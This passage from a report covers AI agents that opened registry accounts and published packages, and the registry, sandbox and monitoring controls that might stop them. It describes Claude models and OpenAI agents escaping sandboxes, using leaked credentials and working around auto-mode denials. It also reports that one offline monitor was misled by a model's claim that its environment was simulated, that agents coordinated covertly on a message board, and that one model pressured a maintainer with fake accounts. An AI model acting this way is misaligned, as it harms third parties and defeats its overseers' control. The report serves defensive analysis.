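The approver is a maintainer of the package. If an agent has opened its own account, the agent is the maintainer and can approve its own work with its own second factor.

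### Limits on new accounts

New accounts usually have to pass an email check first. This stops low-effort abuse, but a confirmed address shows only that a person or program can read messages sent there. Kitts and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents got past the check on RubyGems.

Puzzles and other tests to detect automated sign-ups had more effect on PyPI, where they delayed Claude Mythos 5 for most of its session. They would have stopped a less persistent model, or one with a shorter session. But such tests depend on tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines, and there are fewer of those every year.

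A registry can apply rate limits without telling people from machines. In May, RubyGems planned to keep registration closed until it could tighten the limit on creating accounts and turn on a firewall to filter web traffic, according to SecurityWeek. Suppose a registry allowed each new account one new package a day. OpenAI's agents submitted more than 2,000 packages in two days, so they would have needed over 1,000 accounts, and a limit on account creation would have made those hard to get. However, no reasonable rate limit would have affected Claude Mythos 5, which needed one account and one package.

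A waiting period before a new account's first release would have affected both cases. A wait of a few days would most likely have outlasted Claude Mythos 5's session, which ended when it timed out. On RubyGems, a wait would have given staff time to notice the many new accounts before any of them could publish. npm uses a similar control for existing accounts, making them read-only for 72 hours after a suspicious change.

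An attacker can get past a waiting period by opening accounts in advance. Slopsquatters lose little by waiting, since a name that models keep inventing will be just as valuable next week. A waiting period therefore works best against floods of packages that depend on speed and against agents that run for only hours or days. OpenAI's agents might also have got around it, because they were active on RubyGems for six weeks and some had learned to leave notes for one another. An agent in June could have used an account that another had opened in May.

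### Three routes to a bad release

The table compares the controls in three cases: an agent uses a developer's existing token, an agent opens its own account, or an attacker has taken over a legitimate release pipeline.

| Control | Developer's existing token | Agent's own account | Legitimate pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor authentication | Helps only if the upload asks for it | No help; the agent sets up its own | No help if the pipeline can publish unattended |
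| Token limited to one project | Prevents new names and damage to other projects | No help | Limits the damage to one project |
| Token with a short life | Helps once the token has expired | No help | Little help; the attacker can use it at once |
| Trusted Publishing, with tokens refused | Strong, unless the agent can start the workflow | No help | No help; the registry sees the right workflow |
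| Signed provenance | Can reveal an unusual upload afterwards | No help | Little help; the record is genuine |
| Approval of a staged release | Strong, if the agent can't use the second factor | No help; the agent approves its own release | Strong, if the maintainer checks |
| Email check | No help | Weak | No help |
| Rate limits on new accounts | No help | Strong against floods, weak against one package | No help |
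| Wait before a first release | No help | Strong against short sessions, weak against patience | No help |

The middle column is the weakest because only its bottom three entries are useful, and the registries have developed those least. That is understandable, since the most damaging attacks before 2026 used stolen credentials. As a result, though, most of the work npm and PyPI have done over the past two years would not have stopped either Claude Mythos 5 or OpenAI's agents.

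### An agent with its user's token

A coding agent normally runs with its user's permissions, so it can read any publishing token stored on the machine. It could publish something its user didn't want published if it misunderstood a request to finish a release, or decided that publishing was the easiest way to complete its task.

In the two 2026 incidents, Claude Mythos 5 used a stranger's leaked credentials and OpenAI's agents tried to get other users' keys. Neither incident began with a developer's own token, but an agent that behaves like this would probably use a publishing token if it came across one.

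Outsiders would find it hard to recognise a release that an agent published without permission, because it looks the same in the registry's records as one the user published deliberately. The user might not notice it for some time, and might then withdraw it without reporting it. Public reports therefore probably understate how often this happens.

An agent can also cause a bad release without trying to publish anything. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) includes a scenario from Golan Myers, a researcher at Bloom Security. An agent working on the machine of a popular package's maintainer installs a compromised package, and the malware uses that machine to publish a malicious version of the popular package. The risk grows with the number of packages an agent installs, and Zorz reports Bloom's estimate that agents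 install close to 350 a month on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies. Bloom is a security company and its figure comes from a few dozen organisations, so it may not be typical.

The best protection is to have no publishing token on the machine, which Trusted Publishing makes possible for any package after its first release. Developers still need a credential to install private packages, and npm advises giving build systems a read-only token for that. An agent that can push code to the repository may still be able to start the release workflow, so the release should require approval with a second factor the agent can't reach, such as a hardware key that someone has to touch. An authenticator app on the same computer would provide much less protection.

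### When the pipeline is the attacker's

In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). They exploited weaknesses in the project's automated workflows to get their own code into its build system, then took a short-lived publishing token from a running job. npm's documentation describes such tokens as credentials that "cannot be extracted or reused", but the attackers extracted this one and used it immediately, so its short lifetime didn't stop them.

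The releases also had valid provenance. *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages* (Paganini, 2026) reports that they met level 3 of SLSA, a scale for grading how well a build process resists tampering. The provenance record correctly identified TanStack's pipeline as the source of the packages.

Staged publishing might have stopped the attack, but npm didn't launch the feature until later that month. All 84 versions would have waited for approval, and a maintainer who hadn't made a release would have had good reason to be suspicious. A maintainer in the habit of approving everything could still have let them all through. Under npm's current rules, which allow one version of each package per batch, that would take as few as two batches.

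In June, GitHub made several of the weaknesses harder to exploit. In the commonly exploited situations, its standard tool for fetching a project's code now blocks code submitted by strangers unless the owner opts out. Less trusted workflows can no longer alter stored files that release workflows reuse. These changes make Trusted Publishing safer by protecting the build system it relies on.

A few weeks before TanStack, an attacker had taken over the release process of elementary-data, a Python tool for monitoring data. StepSecurity found that the attacker exploited a flaw in one of the project's workflows and used the temporary token it held to start the normal publishing pipeline on a forged commit, without touching the project's main branch. The result was a malicious package "signed by legitimate CI", in Trend Micro's words. (CI, or continuous integration, means an automated build system.)

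The same pipeline published to two registries. According to heise online's *Script Injection and Data Theft*, the malicious release reached PyPI at 22:20 UTC on 24 April, and a container image followed on GitHub's registry four minutes later. The project's team removed both at 09:45 the next morning, after about 11 hours and 25 minutes. The Telnyx releases in March were available for roughly a third as long. The package had been getting more than a million downloads a month, or at least 15,000 over that period if nobody had pinned an older version.

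PyPI recommends requiring approval before the publishing step. This would probably have stopped the release, provided the stolen token couldn't be used to grant approval. Restricting the project's PyPI tokens would not have stopped it, because the attacker used the project's own pipeline.

The attacks on LiteLLM show how an attacker can move from one route to another. After attackers used a stolen token in March, LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing on PyPI's advice. In October, an attacker published through LiteLLM's own release system. The advice was still good because it removed an easy target, but a pipeline that can publish without a token also lets anyone who controls it do so.

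### A flaw in npm's Trusted Publishing

The npm flaw that became public in October 2026 was in how the registry checked trusted repositories. npm identified each one by its GitHub name, but if an owner renames, moves or deletes a repository, somebody else may then take the old name. GitHub also gives each repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token, but npm didn't check that number. A stranger who took over an abandoned name could therefore publish somebody else's package without stealing any credentials.

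Bloom Security counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined downloads a month. It tested the attack only on its own packages and repositories. A release published through this attack would also have had a valid provenance record naming the repository users expected.

Accounts of the flaw differ on which setups were vulnerable. The Hacker News reports that only setups that had never published a release were, because npm bound a setup to the permanent number after its first successful release. Zorz does not mention this limit, and notes that GitHub's statement leaves open whether older setups were bound retroactively. The Hacker News' version fits Bloom's description of the flaw, so setups already in use were probably safe. If so, configuring Trusted Publishing without using it left an owner more exposed than not configuring it at all.

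Bloom reported the problem on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom says it received no reply after 8 July despite six further messages. On 2 October, GitHub announced that any new setup would expire unless it published successfully within 48 hours. This simple remedy stops attackers from finding setups that have been unused for months. Myers says it is unknown whether anyone exploited the flaw before the announcement.

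### The case against stricter sign-up

Public registries became useful because anyone with a good idea could publish it within hours. PyPI receives more than 900 new projects a day. Most are harmless, and many come from first-time publishers who may give up if the process is slow or intrusive. Checking identity documents would be especially harmful because it would exclude people who lack suitable papers or have good reasons to use a pseudonym. The registry would also have to store and protect sensitive documents.

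A small fee might stop some agents. Claude Mythos 5, for example, tried to get money during its session and failed. But a fee would be harder to pay for students and people without bank cards than for a criminal with a stolen card.

Small teams would have to operate any new system. If a person at PyPI spent five minutes on each new project, 900 projects a day would take 75 hours, or the work of nine or ten full-time reviewers. A grant pays for PyPI's only full-time safety engineer. Ruby's registry is smaller still. Arko (2026) recalls in *Ruby Central's Destructive Legacy* that early in 2025 Ruby Central, the non-profit behind RubyGems, funded three full-time and seven part-time developers to look after the registry and two other large projects. Arko was one of the part-time developers and has since been in a bitter dispute with Ruby Central, but the staffing figures come from Ruby Central's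 archived web pages.

Even GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had to compromise when maintainers objected to the stricter npm token rules it announced in 2025. Socket reports that within days GitHub had added timelines and phased in the enforcement. Those maintainers already had accounts and experience, whereas newcomers put off by a sign-up rule are less likely to complain because they never join the discussion.

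These objections are strong against identity checks and human review of every newcomer, but much weaker against rate limits and a short wait. Rate limits would affect few honest newcomers, since few need to publish dozens of packages in their first week. A new publisher would wait a few days only once, and the registry could run the delay automatically. RubyGems' emergency measure in May was far harsher, since it shut out every new user for four days without warning. Still, a permanent delay of two or three days before a first release would inconvenience newcomers all year, so a registry with few floods might reasonably turn it on only when sign-ups suddenly rise. That would not stop a single agent with a single package, because the agent looks like any other newcomer until somebody examines the code.

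## Limits on the agent and its surroundings

A registry can rarely tell whether a new account belongs to an agent or a person. The company running the agent knows, and it also controls the agent's network connection, credentials and instructions. In August 2026 Anthropic admitted that its cybersecurity tests had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when they needed several.

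### What the agent can reach

The most effective measure is to cut off outbound internet access by running the agent in a sandbox that can connect only to the model. This would have kept Claude Mythos 5 off PyPI and OpenAI's agents off RubyGems. But Anthropic and Irregular thought they had already cut off access. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to check the configuration before every evaluation. Evaluators should also have the model try to break out beforehand, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

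Programming agents usually need packages, so a completely closed sandbox gets in their way. A company can instead run a read-only copy of the registry, so that the agent can download packages but not upload them. This would have prevented the uploads to both PyPI and RubyGems if the agent had had no other way to reach the internet. It would also help against slopsquatting if the company copied only packages it had checked. However, agents compromised an internal package server at OpenAI in 2026, so a proxy (a server that fetches packages on the agent's behalf) is not a complete barrier.

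When a task involves publishing, such as testing a release script, the company can set up a private test registry that accepts uploads but that outsiders can't install from. If Irregular did intend the model to register the missing package name, the exercise needed a registry like this, and Claude Mythos 5 could have finished it without touching the real PyPI. A test registry would not have prevented the RubyGems incident, because OpenAI's agents were publishing only as a way to reach the web.

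### Credentials, scope and approval

Keeping publishing credentials out of the agent's environment protects a developer's existing packages from the developer's own agent. It would not have stopped either incident, because the agents opened their own accounts. It would have kept the security vendor's scanner from leaking the vendor's credentials. Anthropic wants evaluators to keep even the key for the model's own service outside the sandbox.

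None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents stated a scope, meaning which systems the agent may touch. The omission probably mattered most for Claude Opus 4.7, whose task was to break into a fictional company's chat application and which found a real company with a nearly identical name. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It downloaded user records and deleted an account.

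Anthropic reran that transcript with different evidence added. With nothing added, the model acted against the real site in about 69% of reruns. A registration record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference (67%). A banner on the site saying that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read from the site without changing anything. An explicit prohibition in the user's instructions cut the figure to zero. A clear scope would probably have prevented this incident. Whether it would have stopped Claude Mythos 5 is less certain, because that model often ignored a reminder of its scope within a few turns.

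Anthropic now recommends telling a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if somebody has misconfigured the network, but the statement would then be false, and the model would have a reason to treat whatever it can reach as fake.

Human approval of every publish command would most likely have stopped both incidents. Anyone at Anthropic who saw a request to upload a package to PyPI from a test that supposedly had no internet access would have discovered the misconfiguration immediately. At OpenAI, a reviewer would have had to ask why an agent looking up council meetings wanted to publish a Ruby gem. Most agents rarely have a good reason to publish anything, so reviewers would probably not face the hundreds of requests a day that usually make approval a weak control. An approval rule that matches only the usual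 publish command can miss an upload made another way, so the network should also block uploads until someone approves them.

### Tasks the agent can't finish

Agents are more likely to leave their sandbox when they can't complete the task inside it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the hacking test behind the incident had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unsanctioned message board. Anthropic now asks evaluators to confirm that every challenge has a solution before running it.

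An agent also needs a working way to give up. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task as impossible. The command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. The model tried to give up seven more times, and during the same session it broke into a stranger's machine and read someone's personal information. A working abort command might have prevented the incident.

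### Would monitors have caught it?

Anthropic later tested several monitors on the transcripts. It reports that its new live monitors, which check an action before it runs and can block it, reliably catch this behaviour. But it gives no detection rate, and it had the benefit of hindsight because it built these monitors after the incidents to detect sandbox escapes.

The other monitors were not designed for this failure. Cyber classifiers, which ship with Anthropic's products, look for hacking and can end a session after a single flagged turn. Claude Code's auto mode evaluates each proposed action, and if it denies one, the agent sees the reason and can try something else. The offline monitor is another Claude model that reads transcripts afterward, including the agent's written reasoning, and a second-stage filter checks what it flags.

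| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 (PyPI) | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Auto mode: actions denied | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor: actions flagged | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Would have flagged the incident |

The classifiers' perfect score overstates how well they detect misbehavior. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They would have blocked a well-behaved model too, which is why Anthropic turns them off for these tests. But even when Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each classifier flagged more than 40% of turns in every transcript, including many before the model reached the internet. Someone using the released product would therefore have found it very hard to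 carry out such an attack.

Anthropic judged that auto mode would have stopped two of the three incidents. Claude Mythos 5 often tried to get around a denial, but only with fairly simple changes, and auto mode usually blocked those too. After three denials in a row, auto mode asks the user whether to go ahead, so a user would probably have noticed. Auto mode failed on the internal research model, perhaps because auto mode is instructed to allow legitimate hacking exercises and this transcript looked like one.

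The offline monitor would have missed the PyPI case because it relied on Claude Mythos 5's repeated claims that the environment was simulated, and so classified the actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only the user's messages, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions.

However, hiding the reasoning from every monitor would be a mistake, because the offline monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's attack if that model had not noticed the harm and written about it. The obvious solution is to run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either run raises an alarm. That would cost more and produce more false alarms. Anthropic says it is making the offline monitor more robust, and meanwhile it runs an extra classifier aimed at incidents like these.

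OpenAI also found gaps in its monitoring of models' reasoning, which covered most internal coding agents but not the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got in, though it had improved the monitor using what it learned from the intrusion. It also found that the models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same hacking test when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions.

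### What Anthropic changed

After the incidents, Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models by outside organisations, and briefly paused its own. On 31 August it announced the measures under which it had resumed them. A live monitor now ends a test and alerts a person if the model aggressively probes its sandbox or unexpectedly gets internet access. Anthropic also moved its riskiest tests into stronger sandboxes. Organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards have to commit to following the rules on isolation, scope and solvable tasks, and to monitoring each run continuously.

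Anthropic put a similar monitor into its riskier training environments, but had to adapt it because a model penalised whenever the monitor caught it might learn to avoid detection while continuing to misbehave.

Most of these measures would each have stopped the PyPI incident, but they depend on people applying them correctly. Anthropic searched its recent internal tests and found no model that had broken out of its sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources, but it did find several misconfigurations that models had used.

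### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error, stayed on hold. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI reviewed jobs individually before letting them resume, removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing access.

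On 26 August, OpenAI announced that it would monitor the reasoning of all models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol during tests and training that involve tools. When a monitor raises one of its most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A 30-minute rule that started at the upload might have been too late for Claude Mythos 5's package. Anthropic first reported that the package was live for about an hour, but by Hakan's reading of PyPI's log it was live for 18 minutes. An alert when the model settled on its plan, more than 1,300 actions before the upload, would have given staff plenty of time.

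Another escape on 20 September tested the new arrangements. An agent in a training task sent questions to an outside chatbot by using a fault in the environment's domain name system, which translates internet names into addresses. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). At the average rate of the May flood on RubyGems, agents could have submitted about 100 packages in that time.

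OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. On 23 October it announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline replacements and the use of its strongest models to look for ways out of the training environment. OpenAI said that the RubyGems incident appeared to be part of a training run, so removing internet access would have prevented it if the isolation had held.

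OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and also halts output if the system itself fails. Stopping a model after that decision is now much faster, but most of the delay on 20 September came while people were deciding what to do. The job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet.

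The protection is looser once staff start using a model. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model can then reach the internet, OpenAI's source code and its internal messages. OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour, classifiers and monitoring at this stage. Staff using its coding agent, Codex, normally have to turn on a reviewer that refers risky actions back to them. A developer's agent that finds a publishing token is in this second stage, where the offline rules for training don't apply.

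### When the task needs the network

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in its July 2026 test, so the model had no network boundary to cross. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

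Blocking uploads to package registries would not have been enough in this case. If the maintainer had accepted the code, the project's next release could have carried it to users under a trusted name without the agent needing a registry account. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

Companies can reduce the number of tasks that need the live web. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations after Claude submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions. But a saved copy of the web can't replace the live one for every test, and customers will want agents that can book, buy and publish things.

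For tests of unreleased models that need internet access, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. The monitor then becomes the main defence. It should block actions before they happen, because reviewing the transcript an hour later can't take back a package the agent has already published or a message it has already sent.

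### After an incident

The first duty after an incident is to detect it. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that analysed the July disclosures, says that OpenAI and Anthropic held the main records of what their agents had done. It adds that logs no one queries are useful only for reconstructing events afterwards. It also says that the affected companies did not identify the activity themselves. This is unfair to Hugging Face, which publicly reported an intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Lowenstein Sandler itself says that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

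Reading the logs helps only if staff pass on what they find. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled the server outage on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and the hacking tests resumed after the repair. OpenAI has since set clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

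A search can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first review missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which was found only while staff were collecting material for METR. The company's wider search began with a simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review.

| Incident | When it happened | When the agent's operator found it | Public disclosure | Delay |
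|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | 9 September | More than 7 months |
| OpenAI's agents on RubyGems | 11–12 May | No public date | 11 September, by outside researchers | 4 months |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| Claude Mythos 5 on PyPI | 18 July | 24 July | 30 July | 12 days |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | July | No public date | 4 August | At most 5 weeks |

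The registry and the affected users should not have to wait for a public report. The registry needs the names of the packages and accounts, and details of any flaw the agent tried to exploit, so that it can find related uploads and fix the flaw. People who installed the package need to know what it did and which credentials to replace. The agent's operator may be the only one able to identify these people, because the agent's transcript can include whatever the package sent back. Anthropic says it has notified all the parties affected by its four incidents. Lowenstein Sandler says Anthropic notified those affected by the first three within days of starting its review, though the earliest of these incidents dated from April.

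Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies write a duty to notify them into their contracts with AI developers and testing firms. That would help customers, but most people who install a public package have no contract with the company whose agent published it, so they depend on that company's policy. OpenAI's policy is to investigate every failure of its safeguards, even a harmless one, and to disclose it where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and if staff disagree, an internal safety group decides.
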